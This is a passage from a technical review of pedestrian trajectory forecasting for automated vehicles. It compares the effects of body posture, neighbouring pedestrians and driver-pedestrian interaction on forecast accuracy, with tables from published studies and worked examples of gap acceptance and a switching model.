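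Much of this benefit may come from head direction alone. In a comparison restricted to moments with usable keypoints, minADE was 0.56 m without posture, 0.53 m with head direction and 0.51 m with all the joints. Head direction requires only one number per frame, compared with 99 for the full skeleton.

Le and colleagues asked which joints matter, using the same network and dataset with their own selection of people. All distances are in metres:

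| 3D keypoints | minADE, best of 6 | ADE of likeliest path | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Whole body (33) | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Upper body (10) | 0.38 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Lower body (10) | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.65 |

Using only the legs gave the best result on every measure here, with a 13% lower minADE. The network with all 33 joints did worse, even though its input included the ten leg joints. This suggests that JRDB is too small for a network to learn which joints to ignore. With more data, using the whole body might work as well as using only the legs.

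On a smaller part of JRDB that has both kinds of keypoints, 3D keypoints of the lower body cut minADE from 0.42 m to 0.37 m. 2D keypoints cut it only to 0.41 m, whether they covered the whole body or just the legs. The comparison favours 3D, partly because JRDB's camera often cuts off the heads and feet of people nearby, which damages 2D keypoints more. The 3D keypoints also came from fitting a body model to whole sequences, which may use later frames that a forecaster would not have. Le and colleagues caution that such methods may not run in real time on a robot.

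2D keypoints lowered minADE from 1.10 m to 1.02 m on the team's own recordings, made by a robot in university canteens and corridors with a camera that captured whole bodies. The weak 2D result on JRDB is therefore partly due to that dataset's camera.

Neither study shows that a car should watch the legs of people at the kerb. Most people around these robots are free to walk at any time, and their legs show speed and direction as they walk. Legs give little early warning that someone waiting is about to cross. In Kalantarov and colleagues' laboratory study, the head and shoulders started forward well before the knee.

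### Posture in real road traffic

In *Pose and Semantic Map Based Probabilistic Forecast of Vulnerable Road Users' Trajectories*, Kress, Jeske and colleagues recorded pedestrians on the street in Aschaffenburg, Germany, up to 25 m from a moving car. The car's own sensors and software produced all the inputs, without hand-drawn bounding boxes. A network located each pedestrian's joints in the camera image, and a second method reconstructed a plausible 3D pose from them. The forecasting model used the positions of 13 joints over one second to predict the pedestrian's path for the next 2.52 seconds.

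The team measured the distance between forecast and true positions, weighted by the forecast probabilities and divided by the time ahead. They also measured calibration, as the average gap between the stated probability that a person would be inside an area and how often people really were. These are the results for a network that forecasts one bell-shaped distribution:

| Pedestrian | Error without posture | With posture | Calibration gap without posture | With posture |
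|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0.51 m/s | 0.50 m/s | 12.5% | 8.2% |
| Starting | 0.65 m/s | 0.56 m/s | 4.5% | 3.3% |
| Moving | 0.56 m/s | 0.50 m/s | 4.4% | 3.2% |
| Stopping | 0.61 m/s | 0.55 m/s | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| All | 0.57 m/s | 0.51 m/s | 4.9% | 3.4% |

Posture helped most when people started to walk, cutting the error by 14%. If the error grows in proportion to the time ahead, that reduction is about 23 cm after two and a half seconds. This is the most direct support so far for the idea that posture can reveal a start that the past path does not. Posture reduced the error only slightly for people who kept waiting, but this suggests that it did not add false starts on average. The test set has only about 470 pedestrian paths, and only a fraction of those include a start.

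A single bell-shaped distribution cannot show that someone will probably stay but might cross, so the team built a second network that assigns a probability to each 35 cm square of a grid. Adding posture reduced this network's overall error from 0.60 to 0.56 m/s and its calibration gap for starts from 9.5% to 3.5%. For one pedestrian waiting at the kerb, the network without posture spread a small chance of starting over all directions, while the network with posture placed most of that chance on the road. For another pedestrian, who was about to cross, only the network with posture predicted two separate possibilities, standing still and crossing.

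Adding a street map left the grid network's error almost unchanged (0.57 m/s), but it reduced the probability wrongly placed on walls and other fixed obstacles 2.52 seconds ahead from 1.6% to 0.7%. As in Herman and colleagues' study, posture seems to matter more for short-range forecasts and the map for longer-range ones.

### When joints disappear

A forecaster that has learned to rely on joints can fail badly without them. Arashima, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Robust Human Trajectory Prediction via Self-Supervised Skeleton Representation Learning*, tested this on JTA, the computer-generated dataset, with a horizon of 4.8 seconds. They hid joints at random and compared four versions of the forecaster Social-Transmotion:

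| Version | ADE, all joints | 40% hidden | 60% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.92 m | 0.97 m | 1.05 m |
| Missing joints filled in first | 0.92 m | 0.94 m | 0.97 m |
| Trained with half the joints hidden | 0.96 m | 0.96 m | 0.96 m |
| Pretrained skeleton network | 0.90 m | 0.93 m | 1.02 m |

The pretrained version uses a three-layer skeleton network that first learned to reconstruct hidden joints. It was the most accurate version when up to 40% of the joints were missing, but it also depended most on the joints. When Arashima and colleagues removed the skeleton altogether, its error rose to 2.39 m, against 1.56 m for the standard version and 1.24 m for the one trained with hidden joints. A car will often meet people whose joints it cannot find, so the small loss of accuracy in the third row seems acceptable.

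Random gaps in the pose data are also easier to fill than real ones. If a knee is missing in one frame, a model can estimate roughly where it is from the neighbouring joints and the next frame. A parked car hides both legs for many frames in a row, which leaves the model much less information to work from.

### Choosing between 2D and 3D

2D keypoints suit forecasts in the image plane because they share the image's coordinates and need only a camera. 3D keypoints are better for forecasts in metres if the car can measure them well enough at the distance where it has to decide.

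Lidar is the most direct source of three-dimensional posture, but it records far fewer points on a person as distance grows. A lidar that sends a beam every 0.2 degrees in both directions gets about 570 points from a person 1.7 m tall and half a metre wide at 11 m. It gets only about 130 at 23 m and 45 at 39 m, the two stopping distances from 50 km/h. Zheng and colleagues gave their network 256 points per person and saw no clear gain from more, but they did not report the error by distance.

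Two cameras side by side can also measure depth. With cameras 30 cm apart and a typical focal length, a matching error of a quarter of a pixel shifts a point 25 m away by half a metre, which is more than the length of a lower leg. At that range the shape of the body has to come from knowledge of plausible poses, as it did in Aschaffenburg. A single camera also needs this knowledge, and distance becomes a problem for it well before 25 m. Salzmann and colleagues obtained keypoints only about half the time for people within 7 m of the robot, a distance that a car at 50 km/h covers in half a second.

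The computing time for forecasting is unlikely to decide whether to add three-dimensional posture. Li and colleagues' network takes 4.7 milliseconds for 32 pedestrians on a data-centre graphics processor, and the grid network from Aschaffenburg takes 1.1 milliseconds per forecast. Neither figure appears to include the time needed to locate the pedestrians' joints, which a developer would have to measure on the car's own computer with a crowd in view.

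Where depth data is poor, body and head direction may be a sensible compromise. Each is a single angle that can be placed on the map, and in Salzmann's comparison head direction alone accounted for more than half of the reduction in minADE. None of these studies compares 2D keypoints, 3D keypoints and direction on the same pedestrians at the kerb. A developer could run that comparison on the Aschaffenburg recordings, and should include pedestrians whose joints the estimator failed to find.

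## Adding the influence of other pedestrians

A pedestrian who has stood at the kerb for ten seconds may start crossing just because someone beside them did. Their own path and posture may show no sign of this beforehand, but a model that also uses data on the people around them could predict it.

### Groups and followers

In *The Walking Behaviour of Pedestrian Social Groups*, Moussaïd, Perozo and colleagues (2010) analysed about 1,500 groups and reported that up to 70% of people in a crowd walk with friends, partners or family. Pairs are the most common group. In *Probabilistic dynamics of small groups in crowd flows*, van der Laan and Corbetta (2026) tracked more than six million pairs at the central railway station in Eindhoven. If one member of a pair stops at the kerb, the other will probably stop too. In *A qualitative focus groups study*, on attitudes to driverless cars, pedestrians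 said they would rather wait than end up across the road from their friends.

People also follow strangers. *Collective behavior in road crossing pedestrians* (Faria, Krause and Krause, 2010) found that when someone at a crossing set off, the people next to them tended to go before the others. *Cultural influence of social information use in pedestrian road-crossing behaviours* (Pelé, Bellut and colleagues, 2017) used video of crossings with traffic lights at three sites in Strasbourg and four in Nagoya. People crossed against the red light in 41.9% of 3,814 crossings in Strasbourg and 2.1% of 1,631 in Nagoya. Twice as many people in Strasbourg as in Nagoya followed someone who was crossing at red. At green, the first person left later in Nagoya, but the others then followed more quickly. A forecaster trained on how people follow each other in one city may therefore be wrong in another.

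Pelé and colleagues conclude that the presence of other people also discourages pedestrians from crossing at red, but they base this on a weak comparison. In the team's earlier study, people with nobody near them crossed at red 67% of the time in France and 6.9% in Japan, and the rates in the new study were lower. These rates depend heavily on who is counted. The new French rate of 41.9% includes people who arrived at green and had no red light to ignore. Among those who arrived at red, 76.3% crossed against it in Strasbourg and 5.7% in Nagoya.

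Followers are a particular risk for an approaching car because they may copy the person in front without checking the traffic. Pelé and colleagues also mention followers who step out, notice the danger and go back. A forecasting model that correctly predicts the step out may place the person in the middle of the road when they are already back on the pavement.

### Social forces

Helbing and Molnár (1995), in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics*, described walking as if forces acted on each person. Leaving out random variation, a person's acceleration is

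a = (v₀·e − v) / τ + Σ f

The first term returns the person's velocity v to their desired speed v₀ in their desired direction e. The time τ determines how quickly this happens. The sum adds a push f away from each neighbour, with similar terms for walls and the edges of streets. Friends or shop windows can add a pull. For a neighbour who is standing still at distance d, the push is

f = (V/σ) · exp(−d/σ)

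In their simulations, Helbing and Molnár used V = 2.1 m²/s², σ = 0.3 m, τ = 0.5 s and an average desired speed of 1.34 m/s.

Suppose a woman is walking at this speed and a man is standing half a metre away, 40 cm ahead of her and 30 cm to her left. The first term is zero because she already has the velocity she wants. The push away from the man is 7 · exp(−0.5/0.3) = 1.32 m/s², or 1.06 m/s² backwards and 0.79 m/s² to the right. After a tenth of a second, her forward speed has dropped to 1.23 m/s and she is drifting right at 0.08 m/s. In the next step, the first term starts to speed her up again.

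If the neighbour is walking, the model also allows for the space their next steps will need. A man standing still 2 m ahead of the woman and 30 cm to her left pushes her with less than 0.01 m/s². If he is walking towards her at 1.34 m/s, the push is about 2.5 m/s², nearly all of it sideways. Simulated walkers following such rules formed lanes on a busy walkway and took turns at a narrow door, as real crowds do.

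Helbing and Molnár's social force model is less useful at the kerb. It needs each person's destination, which a car does not have, and it has no rule for a pedestrian starting to cross because a stranger did. Adding an attraction between companions could make some pedestrians follow others, but a modeller would have to choose its strength, and Helbing and Molnár left attraction out of their simulations.

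### Pooling and attention

Social LSTM (Alahi et al., 2016) learns from recordings how neighbours influence a person's path. Each person has a recurrent network whose state, a list of numbers, summarises their path so far. At every time step, the program lays a grid over the area around a person, adds up the states of the neighbours in each cell, and passes the sums to that person's network. This step, called pooling, works for any number of neighbours, but it merges the states of people in the same cell and ignores people outside the grid.

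Attention gives each neighbour a separate weight. The network derives a list of numbers called a query from the person whose path it is forecasting, and a list called a key from each person in the scene. It multiplies the query and each key entry by entry, adds up the products to get a score, and turns the scores into weights with the exponential formula used for BA-PTP's attention.

Suppose Anna is standing at the kerb, her companion Ben has just stepped off it at 1.2 m/s, and Carl is standing some way behind them. For illustration, let the first entry of each key indicate closeness to Anna and the second indicate setting off, and let Anna's query be (1, 1.5):

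| Person | Key | Score | Weight | Weight if Ben also waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| Ben | (1, 1) | 2.5 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Carl | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.06 | 0.16 |

The weighted average of their speeds towards the road is 0.92 m/s, whereas a plain average would be 0.40 m/s. The network's summary of the scene now mainly reflects that someone close to Anna has set off. Whether the network then forecasts that Anna will follow depends on how often people followed each other in the training data. In a real network, the entries are learned and seldom have such clear meanings.

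A designer can also build some distinctions between neighbours into a network. The network in *Trustworthy Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction via Pattern-Aware Interaction Modeling* (2025) divides the area around a person into four regions and labels each by whether it contains a neighbour walking in sync with the person, a neighbour in conflict, or no neighbour. Without these labels, according to the paper, the network would estimate a neighbour's influence from distance alone. A companion and a stranger on a collision course can be equally close but affect a person's path very differently.

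### Social-Transmotion: combining cues, then people

Social-Transmotion, a forecaster by Saadatnejad and colleagues, consists of two transformers. The Cross-Modality Transformer processes each person separately, combining cues from past positions, 2D or 3D keypoints, and bounding boxes. The Social Transformer then relates the people to each other. It receives only a summary of each person's motion, so adding another cue does not increase its workload.

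During training, a program hides a whole cue 30% of the time and parts of a cue 10% of the time. One trained network can therefore work with whatever cues are available. The table gives its errors over 4.8 seconds, in metres, for a single forecast path:

| Inputs | JTA, ADE | JTA, FDE | JRDB, ADE | JRDB, FDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past positions | 0.99 | 1.98 | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| With 2D boxes | 0.96 | 1.91 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
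| With 2D keypoints | 0.95 | 1.91 | – | – |
| With 3D keypoints | 0.89 | 1.81 | – | – |
| With all of these and 3D boxes | 0.88 | 1.80 | – | – |

Once the network had 3D keypoints, the other cues added almost nothing. In a separate test on JRDB, 3D keypoints from an ordinary pose estimator lowered ADE from 0.40 m to 0.36 m, although the network had not been trained on such estimates.

Some of the benefit came from the neighbours' posture. With 3D keypoints for only the person whose path it was forecasting, the network had an ADE of 0.92 m and an FDE of 1.91 m on JTA. The neighbours' keypoints therefore account for 3 cm of the 10 cm reduction in ADE from posture, and 10 cm of the 17 cm reduction in FDE. This fits the idea that a neighbour's posture shows where that neighbour is about to go, which affects other people's paths a few seconds later. But the difference may also be partly due to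 testing the network on a combination of inputs that was rare in its training.

Hiding cues during training made the network much more accurate when data were missing. With half the positions and half the 3D keypoints removed, ADE rose to 1.01 m for this network and to 2.82 m for one trained on complete data. Without any keypoints, the first network's ADE was 0.99 m. Arashima and colleagues measured 1.56 m for their standard version of Social-Transmotion after removing the skeleton. Their error may be higher because they had not trained the model to cope with an entire cue missing.

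Saadatnejad and colleagues write that adding cues is "never harmful", which is true of their averages but not of every scene. In their examples of failures, posture did not help when a person changed course halfway through the forecast period, or in a dense crowd. In another example, the network forecast a path through a barrier because it had no information about the surroundings.

### Social-Pose: posture for existing forecasters

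Gao, Saadatnejad and Alahi (2025), in *Social-Pose*, asked whether posture helps forecasters in general or only those designed around it. Their encoder is a transformer that summarises each person's keypoints over time. A program attaches this summary to the summary of the person's path, and the existing forecaster then relates people to each other in its usual way. The team added the encoder to five forecasters and retrained each one. The errors are ADE in metres, over 4.8 seconds on JTA and 2.4 seconds on the German road recordings from Aschaffenburg:

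| Forecaster | JTA, without posture | JTA, with posture | Aschaffenburg, without | Aschaffenburg, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM without neighbours | 1.44 | 1.31 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Social-GAN | 1.66 | 1.49 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Social LSTM | 1.21 | 1.11 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| EqMotion | 1.13 | 1.07 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Autobots | 1.20 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

Posture improved every forecaster by 5% to 25% on JTA, but the gain was only a centimetre in real traffic. Gao and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the shorter horizon and the absence of neighbours in the Aschaffenburg recordings. Sparse sampling may also have contributed, because a slight lean before a step is easier to detect in closely spaced frames. Gao's team used four skeletons per person, a fifth of a second apart, whereas Saadatnejad and colleagues used 25 from one second and reduced the error from 0.44 to 0.40 m/s.

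Noise in the keypoints can make forecasts that use posture less accurate than forecasts without it. The table gives the ADE of Autobots on JTA when the team added random errors to the 3D keypoints during testing. Without posture, its ADE was 1.20 m.

| Keypoints in training | Clean in testing | Noise of 0.2 | Noise of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.90 m | 1.93 m | 2.37 m |
| Noise in half the scenes | 0.96 m | 0.99 m | 1.21 m |

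When given noisy keypoints, the network trained on clean ones did far worse than it would have done without keypoints. Training with some noise increased the error by 6 cm in ideal conditions but prevented most of the loss of accuracy caused by noisy keypoints. If the noise is in metres, a level of 0.2 on each coordinate puts a joint about 32 cm from its true position on average. That is roughly three times the error that Zheng and colleagues measured with camera and lidar, so the test is severe. The simulated errors are also random, whereas a pose estimator may misplace the same joint in the same direction for many frames.

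With 2D keypoints, Autobots had an ADE of 1.02 m on JTA, which was 60% of the improvement gained from 3D keypoints. Hiding the right leg in every frame raised the error only to 1.03 m, but removing half of the frames raised it to 1.18 m and eliminated almost all of the benefit. The 2D network stored missing joints as zeros, which may be why its error rose much more than that of Social-Transmotion, which rose by only 4 cm when half of the 3D frames were missing.

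Gao and colleagues found that adding 2D keypoints cut the ADE of Autobots on JRDB from 0.31 m to 0.23 m. Le and colleagues had found a gain of only a centimetre from 2D keypoints on part of the same dataset. Gao and colleagues used human-labelled keypoints and only scenes with a fixed camera, conditions that are easier than those a moving car would face.

A simulated robot also walked among the people in one JTA clip. It collided in 19 of 288 runs (6.60%) without forecasts, 16 of 288 (5.56%) with Autobots, and 12 of 288 (4.17%) with Autobots and posture. The differences are in the expected direction but too small to rule out chance.

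### Do neighbours matter more than posture?

*Three-Step Hierarchical Transformer for Multi-Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction*, by Delécluse, Wannous and colleagues, separates the two influences more clearly. A first stage extends each person's path into the future from past positions alone. A second adjusts this path using posture. A third applies attention to the forecast paths of everyone in the scene, so that it can correct two people whose forecasts would meet in three seconds even if they are still far apart. The team trained versions with and without posture and neighbours on JTA:

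| Version | ADE | FDE |
|---|---|---|
| Own path only | 1.35 m | 2.94 m |
| Own path and posture | 1.30 m | 2.78 m |
| Paths of everyone | 1.02 m | 2.03 m |
| Paths and posture of everyone | 0.96 m | 1.91 m |

Including neighbours reduced ADE by 33 cm, while including posture reduced it by only 5 or 6 cm. When Saadatnejad and colleagues removed the Social Transformer from a version of their network, ADE rose by a similar amount, from 0.92 m to 1.23 m.

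The networks have not necessarily learned how people respond to each other. JTA's pedestrians are computer-generated, so a network may partly be learning the rules of the software that moves them. Neighbours' paths also show where people can walk. If five people walk round the same corner, a sixth will probably do the same, whether or not they notice the others. Delécluse and colleagues intend their third stage to infer the layout of a scene from these paths, since the network has no map. On a road, a car with a street map would already have much of this information.

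The comparison between forecasters is also less clear than the published rankings suggest. On JTA, Delécluse and colleagues' three-step network has an ADE of 0.96 m, against 0.90 m for Autobots with the Social-Pose encoder. They list Social-Transmotion at 0.94 m, while its own paper gives 0.89 m for the same inputs. Their network was the most accurate in their comparison on JRDB, at 0.33 m against 0.37 m for the next best, and on the Aschaffenburg recordings, at 0.51 m against 0.57 m. But the Aschaffenburg recordings have no neighbouring pedestrians for the third step to take into account, so the advantage there must come from the rest of the network or its training.

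### Testing whether forecasters are socially aware

In *You Mostly Walk Alone*, Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) tested whether trained forecasting models use information about neighbours. They removed neighbours from the input and measured how much worse the forecast became. They measured each neighbour's contribution with Shapley values, which average the change in error from adding that neighbour over all combinations of the other inputs. They also added people from another scene or another moment, who could not have influenced anyone in the original scene.

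Removing all neighbours raised Trajectron++'s minADE from 0.30 m to 0.31 m on ETH and UCY, the recordings from campuses and walking zones, and left it at 0.49 m on nuScenes, the driving dataset. Real neighbours contributed about as little as the random ones. However, removing the other players and the ball from recordings of professional basketball raised the error by 36%, so the network can learn interaction when the data contain enough of it. Makansi and colleagues point out that a contribution near zero does not prove that neighbours had no influence on the people recorded, because the network may have failed to learn that influence.

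Saadatnejad, Bahari and colleagues (2021), in *Are socially-aware trajectory prediction models really socially-aware?*, chose a stricter test. People rarely walk into each other, so a forecaster that understands interaction should rarely forecast that they will. The team took scenes with several pedestrians and searched for small shifts in one person's observed positions that would make the forecast collide. A collision meant that two people's forecast positions came within 20 cm of each other. No observed position could move by more than 20 cm, which is about the average error with which a computer locates a person in a camera image. The search followed the network's own calculations to find the most damaging shifts:

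| Forecaster | Scenes with a collision, original | After the shifts | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social LSTM | 7.8% | 89.8% | 3 cm |
| Social Attention | 9.4% | 86.4% | 6 cm |
| Social-GAN | 13.9% | 85.0% | 3 cm |
| Directional pooling | 7.3% | 88.0% | 4 cm |
| Social-STGCNN | 16.3% | 59.1% | 11 cm |
| PECNet | 15.0% | 64.9% | 7 cm |

The last two forecasters ran on different data, so their figures are not directly comparable with the rest. Shifts designed for one forecaster also caused collisions in 41% to 88% of scenes when applied to others. The social force model had no collisions before the shifts and at most 1.3% afterwards. It avoids collisions by rule, but its forecasts are less accurate. It was also tested only on shifts designed for other forecasters.

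These are worst cases, and ordinary measurement errors do much less harm. Random noise averaging 20 cm raised the collision rate of directional pooling only to 17.6%. The networks also depended heavily on the last observed position. As in the constant-velocity forecast, a small error there distorts the person's apparent speed and heading, which may explain part of the effect. Still, a forecaster that had learned to avoid collisions would predict a path around the neighbour whatever the person's heading. In a simpler test with two people on crossing paths and only slight random noise, Social LSTM and directional pooling both forecast many collisions.

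Saadatnejad, Bahari and colleagues describe the networks as having limited social understanding, rather than ignoring other people. In their example, the search failed when it could not take account of the neighbours' changing forecasts, because the network moved the neighbours' forecast paths out of the way. Their test covers only collision avoidance, so a forecaster could pass it by keeping everyone apart and still fail to recognise two friends walking together, or someone about to follow another person into the road.

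Training on the shifted examples reduced the collision rate of directional pooling from 37.3% to 14.7% with shifts of up to 3 cm. On unaltered scenes, the rate fell from 7.3% to 6.5%, while ADE rose from 0.57 m to 0.60 m.

Another remedy, suggested by later work on vehicles, is to limit how much information about neighbours reaches the forecaster. *Super Agents and Confounders* (2026) found that only a few of the surrounding road users improved a forecast, that many made it worse, and that limiting this information made several networks more robust. If the same is true of pedestrians, a car in a busy street should not simply give its forecaster information about everyone in view.

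### What is missing on roads

Most evidence that accounting for neighbours improves a forecast comes from JTA's simulated crowds. The test with shifted positions used people on campuses and in public squares, and JRDB was recorded by a robot moving among walkers. People in such places continually avoid each other but seldom wait at a kerb. They can also step aside in any direction, whereas people on a crossing mostly walk straight ahead in two opposing streams.

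The road data provide less evidence about the influence of other pedestrians. In nuScenes, including neighbours barely changed the average error, but that average covers vehicles as well as pedestrians, and a rare event such as following someone off the kerb would hardly affect it. The Aschaffenburg recordings have good 3D posture but only one pedestrian at a time. The observations in Strasbourg and Nagoya show that people follow each other across real roads, but nobody used them to test a forecaster.

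A direct test would use moments when one person at the kerb has set off and another is still standing. Researchers could forecast the second person's path with and without the first in the input, then repeat the forecast with a random walker in the first person's place. The sample would need many cases in which the second person did not follow. Otherwise, a model that always predicts following would score well, and a car using it would brake whenever one member of a waiting crowd crossed. PIE would be a reasonable source because it labels everyone who might interact with the car, but its six hours of video from a single city may contain too few such moments.

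## Modelling the exchange between pedestrian and vehicle

A pedestrian waiting at the kerb watches the approaching car as well as the people nearby. The pedestrian may step out if the car slows, and the driver may slow if the pedestrian moves forward. A forecast of what one will do therefore depends on what the other is about to do.

### The gap and the car's speed

Where there is no signal to set priority, a pedestrian has to judge whether there is time to cross. Gap acceptance is the decision to step out because the time gap (the car's distance divided by its speed) is long enough. At 1.4 m/s, a person needs 2.5 seconds to cross a lane 3.5 m wide, and most people want some margin. AlAdawy, Glazer and colleagues (2019), in *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers*, treat a gap of 3.3 seconds as too short for pedestrians to accept. Herman and colleagues' median of 2.84 seconds is lower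 because it describes people already in the car's path, after the accepted gap had shrunk.

A simple model gives the probability that a person accepts a gap g:

P(step out) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(g − g₀)/s))

Here g₀ is the gap that half of all people accept, and s determines how sharply the probability rises around it. Let g₀ be 4 seconds and s be 0.7 seconds, both assumed for illustration. A car 40 m away at 50 km/h leaves a gap of 2.9 seconds, and 17% of people would step out. At 30 km/h and the same distance, the gap is 4.8 seconds and 76% would.

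A driver who slows down offers a longer gap and shows that they have probably noticed the pedestrian. Rasouli, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2017), in *Agreeing to Cross*, analysed the JAAD clips, drawn from about 240 hours of driving. Where there was no traffic signal, most people who crossed did so after the driver had slowed or stopped. The few who crossed although the driver kept going or sped up either had plenty of time (25.7 seconds on average) or expected the car to stop in a traffic jam. In one clip, a woman sets off across a car park without looking, then turns her head, sees that the driver is slowing for her, and decides to continue.

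Keeping the same speed can also be a signal. *Autonomous Vehicles that Interact with Pedestrians* (2018), a survey, describes a study in which drivers maintained their speed or accelerated to show that they would not give way.

### Head turns and gestures

*Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II* (2020), another survey, distinguishes body direction from head turns, in which a person briefly looks around without changing direction. A forecaster that averages head direction over its observation window could miss these turns.

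Rasouli and colleagues report that more than 90% of pedestrians looked at the traffic before crossing. Nobody crossed without looking when the car was less than two seconds away, and more than half of the crossings without looking happened when the car was over ten seconds away or stopping. Adults looked longer the further away the car was, up to a gap of about seven seconds, and older people looked about a second longer than others.

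Looking at the traffic does not show that someone will cross. People looked in 224 (86%) of the 261 crossings that the clips show from before the person set off, and in all 92 cases where someone seemed about to cross but did not. The analysis leaves out 56 people who neither looked nor crossed, because their intention was unclear, so these figures cannot show that looking makes crossing less likely. What a person does after looking depends on the gap in traffic and on the driver.

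Pedestrians respond to drivers more often by stopping or slowing down than by gesturing. Of 162 recorded responses, 71 were stops and 24 were slowdowns, while 13 were hand gestures and 11 were nods. Pedestrians used their hands to thank a driver or to let the car go first, so a program that treated every raised hand as a sign that the pedestrian was about to cross would sometimes be wrong.

### The dispute over eye contact

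AlAdawy and colleagues asked 357 people whether they try to make eye contact with drivers at crossings without traffic lights, and 66% said yes. The team then tested whether people can see a driver's eyes. Participants looked at photographs of one car at distances of 5 to 30 m, in nine lighting conditions. One group of 180 judged whether there was a driver, and another 180 judged where the driver was looking. In the gaze group, 91% of answers at 15 m were "I can't see", as were 60% even at 5 m. Participants who gave a direction were right only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

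The team concludes that pedestrians decide from the car's motion, before they can see the driver. But it assumes in its calculation that the car keeps its speed, while the paper is about cars that slow down for pedestrians. A car that has slowed to 10 km/h takes 5.4 seconds to cover the last 15 m, so the pedestrian has time to wait until the driver's face is visible. Still photographs on a home computer may also show less than a person sees at the roadside.

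Onkhar, Bazilinskyy and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of drivers' eye contact on pedestrians' perceived safety*, used animated videos that favoured eye contact, with a car approaching at only 13 km/h and a zoomed-in view that made the driver easy to see. The 1,835 participants held down a key for as long as they felt safe to cross. Eye contact raised the share of key presses from 31% to 50%. The moments when the driver turned towards the pedestrian or looked away mattered more than a steady gaze or its absence. The car's motion still had a larger effect than the driver's eyes. Participants also faced none of the risk of stepping into a real road.

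Street observations also suggest that the car's motion matters more than explicit signals or eye contact. Dey and Terken (2017), in *Pedestrian interaction with vehicles*, coded videos of busy traffic and found that explicit signals were rare or absent and that eye contact played no major role. *Autonomous Vehicles that Interact with Pedestrians* disputes the conclusion of a study in which nearly 97% of pedestrians gave no explicit signal, on the grounds that the researchers could not track gaze accurately. The objection is fair for eye contact but does not affect the finding on gestures, which are visible on video.

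A pedestrian's gaze may also influence the driver. *Joint Attention in Driver-Pedestrian Interaction* (2018) lists several functions of eye contact, including showing the other person that communication is possible. In a field experiment described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Safe Crossings*, drivers were more likely to stop for a waiting pedestrian who looked them in the eye. An automated car would respond this way only if its software reacted to being looked at.

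Most of these results are compatible if eye contact matters mainly at close range and low speed, after pedestrians have already got most of their information from the car's motion. Onkhar (2025) reaches a similar view in *From sight to insight*, calling eye contact inessential for crossing but a "should-have" because it makes people feel safer. Onkhar also shows that it is hard to measure. With eye-trackers on both people, Onkhar counts eye contact when each looks within 4 degrees of the other, a circle about a metre in radius at 15 m. A car has a camera but no eye-tracker on the pedestrian, so head direction is the more practical input.

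### A model worked through by hand

Kooij, Schneider and colleagues (2014), in *Context-Based Pedestrian Path Prediction*, built a model simple enough to calculate on paper. It covers a person who walks towards the kerb while a car with right of way approaches, and who then either stops or carries on across the road. At each moment the person is either walking at their own steady speed or standing still. The model is therefore a constant-velocity forecast with a switch, and the chance of switching depends on three conditions:

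- **Awareness.** The person has seen the car. Image classifiers estimate from the head whether the person is looking at it now, and the model remembers earlier looks.
- **Danger.** The person and the car would come very close to each other if both kept their present speed and direction.
- **Position.** The person is at the distance from the kerb where people in the training data stopped if they decided to wait.

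The model assigns a probability to each condition and updates it with every new image. The following example uses assumed probabilities and treats the conditions as independent. The pedestrian has been walking. Before the new image arrives, the model assigns a probability of 50% that they are looking at the car now, 20% that they looked earlier, 50% that the situation is dangerous and 50% that they are at the kerb.

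1. The classifiers' output is nine times as likely if the person is looking at the car, so the chance that they are looking rises to 0.90. The chance that they have seen the car, now or earlier, is 1 − 0.8 · 0.1 = 0.92.
2. The predicted closest distance is four times as likely in a dangerous situation, so the chance of danger rises to 0.80.
3. The measured distance to the kerb is three times as likely for someone at the stopping point, so that chance rises to 0.75.
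4. All three conditions hold with a probability of 0.92 · 0.80 · 0.75 = 0.55. Suppose that a walker stops during this step with a probability of 0.60 if they all hold and 0.05 otherwise. The chance of stopping is then 0.55 · 0.60 + 0.45 · 0.05 = 0.35.
5. The person's newly measured position is twice as likely if they are still walking. This lowers the chance that they have stopped to 0.35 / (0.35 + 2 · 0.65) = 0.21.

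If the classifiers' output is instead nine times as likely when the person is looking away, the chance that they have seen the car is 0.28, the chance of stopping in step 4 is 0.14, and the final figure is 0.08.

To forecast the path, the program repeats step 4 without new measurements. If conditions stay the same and no one who stops starts again, the person who looked has a 33% chance of still walking two steps later, compared with 68% for the person who did not look. The forecast extends further into the road for the person who did not look, although both people have walked the same way so far.

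In this model, looking makes a pedestrian more likely to stop only when the car is dangerously close. If the gap is long, a pedestrian who has looked walks on. The model is therefore consistent with the JAAD clips, in which most people look before they cross.

When predicting one second ahead, Kooij and colleagues' model was more accurate than the same switching model without the three conditions. It also slightly outperformed a method that needed much more computing time. The evidence is limited to 58 recordings of four men who, like the driver, were following instructions, so the probabilities of stopping describe acted behaviour. *Context-based path prediction for targets with switching dynamics* (Kooij, Flohr and colleagues, 2019) returned to the approach, and *Crafted vs. Learned Representations in Predictive Models* (Pool, Kooij and Gavrila) compared a model of this type with a recurrent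 network on the paths of cyclists.

### Forecasts that depend on the car's plan

The danger condition already depends on the car's speed. If a pedestrian is 3 m from the car's path and walks towards it at 1.4 m/s while the car is 30 m away, a car travelling at 50 km/h would reach the crossing point at almost the same time as the pedestrian. At 30 km/h, they would miss each other by 2 m, so the model gives a lower chance that the person will stop. But the model uses only the car's present speed. If the planner is about to brake, the forecast will be out of date before the car acts on it.

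The table shows how much the plan can matter for a person at the kerb and a car 45 m away travelling at 50 km/h. It uses the gap acceptance formula with the values assumed earlier.

| Time from now | Gap at steady speed | Share who would step out | Gap if the car brakes at 3 m/s² | Share who would step out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 3.2 s | 25% | 3.2 s | 25% |
| 1 s | 2.2 s | 7% | 3.0 s | 19% |
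| 2 s | 1.2 s | 2% | 2.9 s | 18% |
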